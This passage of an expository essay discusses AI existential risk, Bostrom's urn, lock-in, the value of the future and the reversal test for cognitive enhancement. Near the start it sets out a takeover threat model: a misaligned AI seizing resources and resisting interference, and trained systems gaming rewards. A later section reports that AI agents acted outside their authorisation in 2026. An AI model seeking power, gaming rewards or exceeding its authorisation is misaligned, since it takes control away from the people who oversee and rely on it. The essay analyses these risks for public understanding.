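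If the system's aims conflicted with ours, it might take resources we depend on or stop us from interfering. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon doubt that a highly intelligent system would keep pursuing goals so alien to ours. They argue that the systems that could threaten humanity would need the kind of intelligence that includes reflecting on one's own goals. Such a system would look for ethical coherence and might abandon a terrible goal. Bostrom defends the opposite view, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. He means intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and that skill does not determine which ends an agent has. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened large parts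 of humanity without ever examining themselves in the way Müller and Cannon describe.

Another objection is that people build these systems and can choose how. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans control much of the process that creates AI. Companies also have no commercial interest in causing a catastrophe. However, developers of modern AI often train a system by rewarding results without specifying how it should get them, and this can go wrong in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded points, and the system steered in circles collecting them without finishing the race. Or the system may learn a habit that works only in training. One system learned to collect virtual shields as protection from monsters, then kept collecting them in a world without monsters.

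These examples support the third premise better than the fourth or fifth. They show that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but the boat that went in circles gained no power over anyone. To conclude that disempowerment would follow, one must also assume that power would help achieve the unwanted goals.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also argues that instrumental convergence concerns a wide range of possible goals, whereas engineers and training data will determine the goals of real systems. Bales and colleagues agree that the argument for instrumental convergence would be better if its defenders paid more attention to those goals. AI systems may also not adopt every subgoal the argument predicts. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself, because it couldn't be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Drexler thinks people can build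 advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith replies that goals are so useful for complicated tasks that designers will add them on purpose or training will produce them by accident.

Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat these arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof, and they report that experts agree little about how likely catastrophe is.

### Bostrom's urn

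People could also destroy their own prospects with no rival involved. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Sooner or later, somebody would have destroyed a city, even if a government had tried to prevent it. The government could have banned nuclear physics, but it couldn't have explained why without giving the secret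 away, and students or foreign scientists would have worked it out anyway. It could have confiscated glass, but broken pieces would have remained everywhere.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough away from its present "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

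- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves global problems that require cooperation, especially when countries think their security is at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

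Greater intelligence would let us draw faster. Suppose that one ball in 10,000 is black and that each draw is independent. After *n* draws, the chance that we have drawn at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

At 100 inventions a year, the chance of having drawn a black ball reaches 63 per cent after a century. At 1,000 a year, it reaches 63 per cent after ten years, but by then we have also drawn as many white balls as we would have in a century at the slower rate. Drawing faster brings the danger forward but doesn't raise the risk per invention. That risk falls only if people use their intelligence to recognise black balls before drawing them or to prepare for them.

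Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, inspect them and hold them back. He therefore rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. This is compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns what happens if institutions stay roughly as they are.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says that nobody has shown him data in which small groups become able to do more and more harm with guns, germs, planes or computers. He also warns that extreme cases are a bad basis for policy. His point about data is a good reply to the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It has less force against the possibility of a single black ball, because a discovery like Szilard's in the imagined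 history would show no trend beforehand. The lack of a trend also makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

Intelligence can remove vulnerabilities as well as create them. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable, as it would if doctors found a vaccine for an engineered germ. A clever scientist may also see a danger early, as Szilard did when he tried to persuade other physicists not to publish. But the warning he and Einstein later sent President Roosevelt helped start the project that built the atomic bomb.

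### Lock-in

Bostrom thinks a civilisation would need much more effective policing and global governance to protect itself against black balls in general, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. The same powers could keep a bad government in office forever. This would be an example of *lock-in*, a state of affairs that cannot be changed once established.

Most regimes have ended because rulers died, soldiers mutinied or someone made a mistake. A ruler with sufficiently intelligent machines might predict each revolt and replace the soldiers. He could then make his rule permanent, and everyone else would lose every future in which it ends.

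Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers the first settlement of space, which could begin within decades or even years if AI speeds up industry enough. The settlers would soon claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us. If those resources go to whoever arrives first, a handful of people could end up owning most of them. Sharing them equally among everyone then alive might also go badly if trade were restricted and many owners wasted their share.

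Locking in an arrangement permanently is risky because people are often wrong about which arrangements are good, although it would protect good ones, such as an end to slavery. MacAskill notes that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. If an ancient empire could have fixed its laws forever, it would probably have made slavery permanent. One way MacAskill suggests to keep options open is to make commitments explicitly temporary. A treaty on space that expired after twenty years would be an example.

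### When is waiting worth more than acting?

*Option value* is what it is worth to keep a choice open until we know more. A town can build a dam this year or next year. If the rock under the valley is sound, which has a probability of 60 per cent, the dam is worth 100. If the rock is weak, the water will ruin the valley for good, a loss of 80. Building now is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 80 = 28$$

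The town could instead spend the year on a survey that will show for certain whether the rock is sound, and then build only if it is. The delay would reduce the dam's value from 100 to 90, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 0 = 54$$

Waiting is worth 26 more than acting. In general, let *p* be the chance that things go well, *L* the loss if they go badly and *c* the cost of delay. Waiting for full information beats acting now whenever

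$$(1-p)\,L > p\,c$$

In the town's case the left side is 32 and the right side is 6.

If the town could undo its mistake by draining and restoring the valley at a cost of 5, building now would instead be worth 58, slightly more than waiting. If the town waited a year and learned nothing from the survey, it would face the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth only 22.

A more intelligent geologist could make the delay unnecessary by judging the rock correctly from existing maps. Intelligence can therefore replace waiting, but it also lets people do more things that they can't undo, some of which involve enormous losses. If building the dam without a survey had a 99 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000, its expected value would be −1. Delay has its own dangers, and uncertain outcomes can also include unexpectedly large gains, as Bostrom and Ord reply to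 arguments from risk. But we can often still get postponed gains later, whereas no one can restore the valley.

### Reachable is not reached

Even an agent who avoids every irreversible loss may not end up with a good outcome. Take an agent who can bring about outcomes worth 0 or 10, and let greater intelligence add two more, worth −100 and 100. What the agent gets depends on how it chooses:

| The agent picks | Value before | Value after |
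|---|---|---|
| the best outcome | 10 | 100 |
| an outcome at random | 5 | 2.5 |
| the worst outcome | 0 | −100 |

Adding outcomes to a set leaves its best member at least as good as before and its worst at least as bad. Someone who picks the worst outcome may be mistaken about what is valuable. Sometimes nobody picks the outcome, as when several countries each arm themselves for sensible reasons and end up in a war none of them wanted.

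MacAskill argues that humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. He separates *Surviving*, the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from *Flourishing*, the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is the first multiplied by the second. His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80 per cent and 10 per cent:

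$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$$

If we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future would then be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, its expected value is 0.08, counting catastrophe as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. It would be 361 times as large if the chance of avoiding catastrophe were 95 per cent and the future would then be 5 per cent as good as the best feasible one.

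All this depends on Flourishing being low, a claim that MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend in an essay in the same series. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war and little animal suffering. It could still contain a terrible flaw that hardly anyone noticed. Its citizens might own vast numbers of digital minds that ought to be free. Or they might have given those minds the vote, and human values have disappeared as a result. Or they might spend their resources on machines that do nothing but feel bliss, when a good life also requires friendship and knowledge.

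Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future is more like the product of such factors than their sum. If five factors each reach 80 per cent of their maximum, the product is only 33 per cent. One factor at 10 per cent would limit the future's value to 10 per cent of its maximum, even if the others were perfect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles, so if a future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, an 11 per cent chance of the best, with extinction otherwise, is a better prospect than getting that future for certain. Many people would find this hard to believe about the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble on behalf of others might be wrong even if the prospect were better.

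Flourishing is also measured relative to the best feasible future. If more intelligence makes a better future feasible, every other future gets a lower score, although nobody in it is any worse off. A low score can therefore mean that the best future is extremely good rather than that ours is likely to be bad.

MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that it is hard to do anything about Flourishing. Since we have almost no idea what the best society would be like, he suggests aiming instead for what he calls *viatopia*, a condition from which society could steer towards whatever turns out to be best. Viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views and careful ways of making big decisions.

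### Do safeguards keep up?

Intelligence produces dangers as well as cures, warnings and safeguards, so we have to compare how fast it produces each. Suppose research creates ten new dangers a year and people need two years to find a safeguard against each. Then at any time, about 10 × 2 = 20 dangers have no safeguard.

| | New dangers a year | Years to find a safeguard | Dangers without a safeguard |
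|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Both ten times faster | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Dangers ten times faster, safeguards twice as fast | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Dangers twice as fast, safeguards ten times faster | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

If new dangers and the safeguards against them speed up equally, the risk in any one year stays the same while cures and other benefits arrive ten times faster, which is a net gain. If safeguards lag behind, the number of dangers without safeguards grows fivefold.

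Ord thinks AI systems that improve AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. Companies could develop new capabilities faster than researchers learn to make them safe, and faster than society can understand and respond. He states this in his introduction, citing earlier work by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, and doesn't derive it from his equations. The claim is plausible because many safeguards need trials, laws or agreement between countries, which take time however fast anyone thinks. But some dangers, such as nuclear weapons, also have bottlenecks, and some safeguards, such as software fixes, can be almost instant, so the balance may differ from one technology to another.

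Ord is also concerned that a single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. He adds that if each new system is far more capable than the last, society gets no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones, and that a company a few months ahead could pull so far away from its rivals that it wins everything. He mentions possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capabilities may increase each month and compulsory pauses at set levels.

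### Calls to slow AI development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for improving AI more slowly. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and during 2026 AI agents built by more than one company acted outside their authorisation. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

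In his September essay, Amodei proposes that each leading company give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November he added proposals for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), these include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The value of such a wait depends on what evaluators can learn in that time. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build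 powerful AI first.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes harm more likely but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

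Others think the plan is too weak. The US congressman Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, but Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's rush towards superintelligence encourages them to rush as well.

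A company that waits while its rivals don't also loses its lead as well as time. Amodei therefore wants coordination, for which he needs governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

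## Is the present level of human intelligence the best one?

People who fear that greater intelligence would lead to worse weapons rarely want humans to become less intelligent. If both more and less intelligence would make things worse, the present level must be better than any level near it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue that many opponents of enhancement are committed to this conclusion without good reason. They suspect *status quo bias*, which means judging an option better only because it is the existing one.

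Bostrom and Ord assume that doctors can raise intelligence safely and affordably, for instance by genetic engineering. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, leaving aside moral rules that might forbid the method whatever its results. They don't assume that intelligence is a single quantity, and the same question can be asked about memory, verbal fluency or spatial reasoning. Nobody can calculate the long-term consequences, so people have to rely partly on intuition, as they do when deciding whether to marry. A bias in those intuitions could distort the whole debate.

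### Do people favour what they already have?

In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers rewarded two groups of students for filling in a questionnaire, giving one group mugs and the other chocolate bars. The students could then swap by raising a card, but about 90 per cent kept what they had.

If the groups are equal in size and chance decides who gets which gift, about half the students should end up with the one they like less, however popular each gift is. Suppose 80 per cent prefer chocolate. Half of them, or 40 per cent of all the students, get a mug. Half of those who prefer mugs, another 10 per cent, get chocolate. So 50 per cent should want to swap, but only about 10 per cent did.

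The students may have grown fond of their gifts. Someone who likes a mug more once it is hers makes no mistake by keeping it, so Bostrom and Ord accept that the experiment may not reveal a bias in their sense. Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, and described one as that group's existing service.

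| | Chose their own group's service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Customers with unreliable service | 58.3% | 5.8% |

If everyone had picked at random, each combination would have received about 17 per cent of the choices. Reliable service was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have had different needs. But their needs would have to differ a great deal to produce this pattern.

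Another study avoided this problem by asking people to imagine that a great-uncle had left them money and to choose among four investments. An investment was much more popular when a large part of the inheritance was already in it, even though participants read that the cost of switching was insignificant.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, seems to be part of the explanation. Psychologists asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. Given this description, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When the psychologists said instead that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22 per cent chose it, although both descriptions mean that 200 survive.

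Most changes bring both gains and losses. Someone who counts every loss double will reject a change that brings a gain of 150 and a loss of 100, because she counts the loss as 200. She will therefore stay with the status quo even when changing it would be an improvement.

None of these studies concerned enhancement. Bostrom and Ord treat them as grounds for suspicion and note that it is hard to prove anyone irrational. They propose a test for whether the suspicion is justified in a particular case.

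### The reversal test

The reversal test applies to people who think that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall. We ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall. If they say yes, they need to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the test concerns *local optima*, values from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Let V(x) be the value of the consequences when the quantity has level x. If V is a smooth curve, a small change h gives approximately

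$$V(x+h) \approx V(x) + V'(x)\,h$$

where V′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. If the slope is positive, a small increase is an improvement. If it is negative, a small decrease is. Both changes can make things worse only at a peak, where the slope is zero. A quantity that can take a wide range of values typically has few peaks, so it would be surprising if its actual level just happened to be at one.

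Bostrom and Ord quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who doubts that a general rise in intelligence would be a benefit. He argues that intelligence gives people an advantage over others, which disappears if everyone gains equally. He asks what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if all could go there. But by the same reasoning, it wouldn't matter if everyone became slightly less intelligent. Few people would accept that, because doctors and engineers use their intelligence for more than competing with one another.

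The test also applies to quantities other than intelligence, such as lifespan. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that very long lives might be worth less to the people living them. The Council recognised that this might also be a reason to shorten present lives. It said it would not favour doing so, although it didn't consider the present average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject. They say that if it thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should explain why.

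Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they haven't designed. He also seems to think that parents already influence their children too much, so he would welcome a change in the opposite direction.

### Three ways to answer

Apart from an appeal to evolution, Bostrom and Ord consider three ways in which an opponent could defend the present level of intelligence.

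One reason to keep the present level of intelligence, even if a higher one would be better, is *transition costs*, the burdens of moving from one state to another. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because the transition costs could outweigh the benefits. Similarly, if children became more intelligent, schools might have to rewrite their curricula, inventors might have to make games harder, and some parents might struggle to keep up with their children.

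Bostrom and Ord reply that the drawbacks of the transition would occur once, whereas the benefits would be permanent. If the drawbacks amount to 100 units and the benefits to 5 units a year, the benefits exceed the drawbacks after 20 years. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. Many clever children have less clever parents, and nobody concludes that those children should have been less talented. But Bostrom and Ord concede that weighing every drawback against every benefit would be very difficult, and a biased person might exaggerate the drawbacks.

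An opponent could also argue that, even if the present level isn't the best, changing it might bring large losses and only small gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of modern humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen our technology, let alone music, poetry and humour. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about the results of enhancement is a strong consideration in its favour.

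The tribe can't imagine what it is missing, just as the chimpanzee has no idea that telescopes could be built. But the example is weak evidence that such gains are likely, because we know how this case has turned out so far and we judge it by tastes that developed along with our brains. The Neanderthals also had large brains, and they died out. The expected gains would have to outweigh the expected losses, and we can't tell from one successful case whether they do.

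The third answer comes from *person-affecting* ethics. On this view, we ought to benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general reason to create people with better lives. Suppose parents choose one embryo over another because it will grow into a more intelligent child. Their choice does not make that child better off, because she would not have existed otherwise.

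Bostrom and Ord reply that most of us would still think it bad to deliberately select embryos for a disorder that causes severe intellectual disability. Our reasons may also support selecting for higher intelligence. For example, people alive today could benefit from a more capable younger generation that found more cures and could better afford to care for them in old age.

The reply is simpler when the person already exists. Almost everyone thinks it would be foolish to eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent. If a slight loss of intelligence would be bad for me, a slight gain should be good for me, unless my present level happens to be the best possible one.

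A very large rise is a harder case because it might turn me into a different person. Bostrom and Ord point out that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. The comparison weakens the worry but doesn't remove it. A child develops gradually into a kind of life that other people already know, while a radical enhancement might be sudden or lead to a kind of life that nobody knows yet.

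### Poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord also devised a *double reversal test*, which is meant to account for transition costs, risk and person-affecting reasons together. It uses an imagined disaster. Suppose that a population has an average intelligence score of 100.

1. A hazardous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. The chemical will cause mild brain damage and reduce the average score to 95.
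2. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by 5 points. People take it, and the average stays at 100.
3. Many years later, the chemical starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, people's brains will recover and the average will rise to 105.
4. People could prevent this rise by pouring more poison into the water or by having brain surgery. This seems absurd, so they let the average rise.

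They choose 105 over 100 by letting intelligence rise. If the water had never been poisoned, the same therapy would have taken them from 100 to 105. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using it then too.

"Status quo" can mean the present level of a quantity, here 100, or it can mean whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two coincide in ordinary life, which makes it hard to tell which of them a person wants to preserve. In the story they come apart twice:

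| What a person wants | When the poison arrives | When the poison disappears |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the average at 100 | Take the therapy | Add more poison |
| To let things take their course | Refuse the therapy | Do nothing |
| To have a higher average | Take the therapy | Do nothing |

Most people would take the therapy and later do nothing. A preference for higher intelligence explains both choices, whereas attachment to the present level and a dislike of intervening each explain at most one.

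People may also refuse to add poison because they think it is wrong to damage brains, even if they think 100 is the best level. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difference between acting and allowing may matter morally, but they ask only about consequences. To avoid this problem, suppose the chemical will stay in the water unless the town buys a cheap filter. Someone who thinks 100 is better than 105 should vote against the filter, but few people would.

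Bostrom and Ord consider two further differences between the poisoned world and ours. People who have lived with the therapy for years might be more comfortable with its effects, though Bostrom and Ord doubt this would matter much. Direct enhancement might set a dangerous precedent and lead to further increases. In reply, they imagine a series of disasters, each followed by a new therapy, after which the poison disappears. After ten rounds of 5 points each, the average IQ would be 150. They ask at which round people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

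This challenges anyone who fears a slippery slope but can't say where it becomes dangerous. But such a point may exist even if they can't name it. If the best average were 120, the fifth round would make things worse, and people might have no way of knowing this beforehand.

### Who has paid for the therapy?

Christian Weidemann, in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), says the double reversal test is useful in some cases but potentially confusing. For many enhancements, he argues, the practical moral question may be how the transition costs compare with the benefits.

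We can see the problem by adding some costs to the story. Suppose the therapy costs 30, and adjusting schools and laws to a higher or lower level of intelligence costs 15. Suppose also that a 5-point fall would do harm worth 60, and a 5-point rise would do good worth 40.

| Decision | If people act | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Take the therapy when the poison arrives? | −30 | −60 − 15 = −75 |
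| Add more poison when the old poison disappears? | 0 at best | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Take the therapy in a world without poison? | 40 − 15 − 30 = −5 | 0 |

People in the poisoned world should take the therapy and later let their intelligence rise, as Bostrom and Ord expect. But people in a world without poison should refuse the therapy, because it would leave them worse off by 5. When the poison disappears, people in the poisoned world have already paid for the therapy to prevent brain damage, so the rise costs them nothing more.

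Bostrom and Ord claim that a person's final judgement in the double test already includes transition costs. In this example, the judgement includes the cost of adjusting to a higher level but not the cost of the therapy. They assume that the therapy is affordable, and if it cost less than 25, people in both worlds should take it. But that is an assumption about price, and we can't judge from our reaction to the poisoned-water story whether it holds for any actual enhancement.

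### When the test favours the present level

Bostrom and Ord don't think every enhancement would be good. Suppose a treatment could safely make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, vehicles and buildings suit people of present heights, so the change would have disadvantages, and it has no obvious benefits to make up for them.

The double test gives the same result. If average height were about to fall, we might have reason to prevent this with growth hormone. If the cause of the fall later disappeared, we might then have reason to stop the hormone treatment, so that people didn't become taller than they are now. We want to keep height at its present level in both situations, whereas we would let intelligence rise.

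The test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. Suppose a soup contains 8 grams of salt and would taste best with 10. Adding 1 gram would improve it. Adding 5 would make it worse, because 13 is further from 10 than 8 is, and removing 5 would also make it worse. A cook can therefore reject both 5-gram changes without believing that the current amount is ideal.

To see how much the size of the change matters, take a scale from 0 to 100 on which the present level is 50. Suppose that the best level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale and that things get steadily worse with distance from it in either direction. A change of *h* steps towards the best level does harm if that level is less than *h*/2 steps away. For changes of up to 50 steps, we therefore have

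$$P(\text{both changes do harm}) = \frac{h}{100}$$

The probability is 2 per cent for changes of 2 steps, so someone who rejects both has a lot to explain. It rises to 40 per cent for changes of 40 steps, where rejecting both is not surprising.

The reversal test supports slight enhancement much better than it supports creating posthumans. This also partly defends the President's Council, which expressed concern about "substantially longer lifespans", because someone can consistently welcome five extra years of life while fearing five hundred.

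Equality is another exception, though only for some people. Suppose only the wealthy could afford an enhancement. Bostrom and Ord ask opponents whether slight brain damage to the wealthy would be an improvement, since it would reduce inequality. Opponents who say no must explain why the present intelligence of the wealthy is best. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether it would have been better, when only elites had access to education, if nobody had learned to read.

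The question works differently for a person of average welfare. Take three people with welfare of 5, 10 and 15, and measure inequality by the average squared distance from the mean:

| Change | Welfare of the three | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 10, 15 | 16.7 |
| The best-off person gains 2 | 5, 10, 17 | 24.2 |
| The best-off person loses 2 | 5, 10, 13 | 10.9 |
| The middle person gains 2 | 5, 12, 15 | 17.6 |
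| The middle person loses 2 | 5, 8, 15 | 17.6 |

A gain for the best-off person increases inequality and a loss reduces it, but for the person in the middle, either change increases inequality. Someone who cares about equality can therefore object to changing the middle person's welfare in either direction without being biased, as Bostrom and Ord accept. Enhancing the middle person could still be good overall, because the benefit to that person could outweigh the small increase in inequality.

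### What does the explanation have to show?

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks that opponents of enhancement can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord don't recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

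Bostrom and Ord's wording gives some support to the demand for clarification. They ask the opponent to explain why changing the quantity cannot improve our position, on the grounds that local optima are rare. This suggests that the opponent has to show that the present level is a local optimum. But they also accept transition costs as an answer, and a person who appeals to those costs may admit that another level would be better if we could reach it without them. Similarly, a driver can stay in the slower of two lanes because changing lanes isn't worth the trouble, without thinking that her lane is the best one.

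So an adequate explanation only has to show why the change would not be worth making. That is easier than showing that the present level is a peak, and it allows more kinds of answer. For example, an existing thing may deserve protection even if something better could replace it, a possibility Bostrom and Ord don't discuss.

Bostrom and Ord also infer too much from the test. They conclude that status quo bias affected people's earlier judgement if those people change their minds after considering the reversed question. But the question may have drawn attention to something they hadn't thought about. A person who has only considered the dangers of clever criminals may think of clever doctors for the first time when asked about lowering intelligence. Her earlier view was one-sided, but not necessarily because she was attached to the status quo.

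Supporters of enhancement may also be biased. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (Hofmann 2020) contrasts status quo bias with a *progress bias*, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents could accuse supporters of favouring the new. The reversal test can't detect such a bias, because someone who approves of every increase in intelligence and rejects every decrease passes automatically, even if she has no idea whether the next increase would do any good. One could ask her at what level she would stop, and why.

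### Can we adjust one trait at a time?

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) objects to debates that treat speculative technologies as if they were about to arrive. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real. He complains that Bostrom and Ord reverse this burden by requiring people who decline to prepare for an unknown future to justify themselves. He compares this with creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt.

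The comparison is only partly fair. The test puts a burden on people who claim that both more and less intelligence would be worse, not on those who say "I don't know" or doubt that the technology will ever exist. Nordmann may be right that ethicists should spend their limited time on technologies we already have, but that doesn't settle whether a particular answer to the question about intelligence is consistent.

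He also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. He grants that this objection doesn't apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test. His more serious complaint about both tests is that a human being is not a collection of parameters that one can optimise "in isolation of each other".

A population with two traits, inventiveness and caution, shows why this matters. Inventive people create useful things, and cautious people prevent accidents. If one trait gets ahead of the other, however, people either invent dangers faster than they can manage them or become too timid to use their inventions. Suppose that the value of the result is the sum of the two scores minus twice the gap between them:

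$$V = x + y - 2\,|x - y|$$

| Inventiveness (x) | Caution (y) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |

When inventiveness and caution are both at 5, changing either one alone makes things worse. Someone who opposes both more and less inventiveness can therefore pass the reversal test by explaining that caution will stay at 5. But raising both traits to 6 increases the value from 10 to 12, so the present combination isn't the best one. The present level of a trait can be the best one while everything else stays the same, without being the best overall.

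The example supports Nordmann's complaint, because the reversal test would miss the improvement if applied to each trait separately. But the example doesn't support keeping people as they are. A defender of enhancement could reply that doctors should raise caution along with inventiveness, or that governments should introduce better safety rules in place of greater caution.

The result also depends on how much harm the gap does. If the penalty were half a point per step instead of two, raising inventiveness alone to 6 would increase the value to 10.5. An opponent therefore has to say which other traits depend on the present level of intelligence, and how strongly. Pointing out that human traits are connected is not enough, because a change in one could also make the others more useful.

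Height is a similar example, except that it is matched to buildings rather than to a second trait. People of present heights fit through present doorways, and taller people would fit if doorways were taller too. If human traits and institutions have had a long time to adjust to one another, their present levels may be local optima much more often than randomly chosen levels would be. Bostrom and Ord's point that local optima are rare would then be less persuasive.

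### From "less is worse" to "more is better"

Suppose an opponent rejects both raising and lowering human intelligence and can't explain why. She has failed to defend her view that the present level is best, but her failure doesn't prove that more intelligence would be better. She may be wrong to reject a decrease, or the present level may be best for reasons that neither side has discovered.

To reach a conclusion about slight enhancement, we also need to know how likely it is that the present level is a peak. Leaving aside cases in which a small change makes no difference, a slight fall makes things worse if the slope is positive or if we are at a peak. A slight rise makes things better only if the slope is positive. So

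$$P(\text{a rise is better}) = P(\text{a fall is worse}) - P(\text{peak})$$

Suppose we are 95 per cent sure that slightly lower intelligence would be worse. If we put the chance that the present level is a peak at 5 per cent, slightly higher intelligence has a 90 per cent chance of being better. If we put the chance of a peak at 60 per cent, the chance that a slight rise would be better falls to 35 per cent. A low chance of a peak is reasonable if all we know about a quantity is that it can take many values. But natural selection has acted on human intelligence for millions of years, and someone who thinks that was long enough to reach a peak could reasonably choose a much higher figure.

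## Did evolution set human intelligence at its best level?

The strongest case that it did is that selection has had plenty of time. People differ in intelligence, and they inherit part of the difference. If people slightly above or below the average had regularly left more surviving children, the average would have moved in their direction until moving further no longer helped. After millions of years, we should expect intelligence to be near the level that leaves the most surviving children, and any easy improvement should already have happened.

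Selection can certainly be fast. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers a fraction *s* more surviving children. To grow from a share p<sub>0</sub> of all copies of the gene to a share p<sub>1</sub>, it needs about

$$T = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}$$

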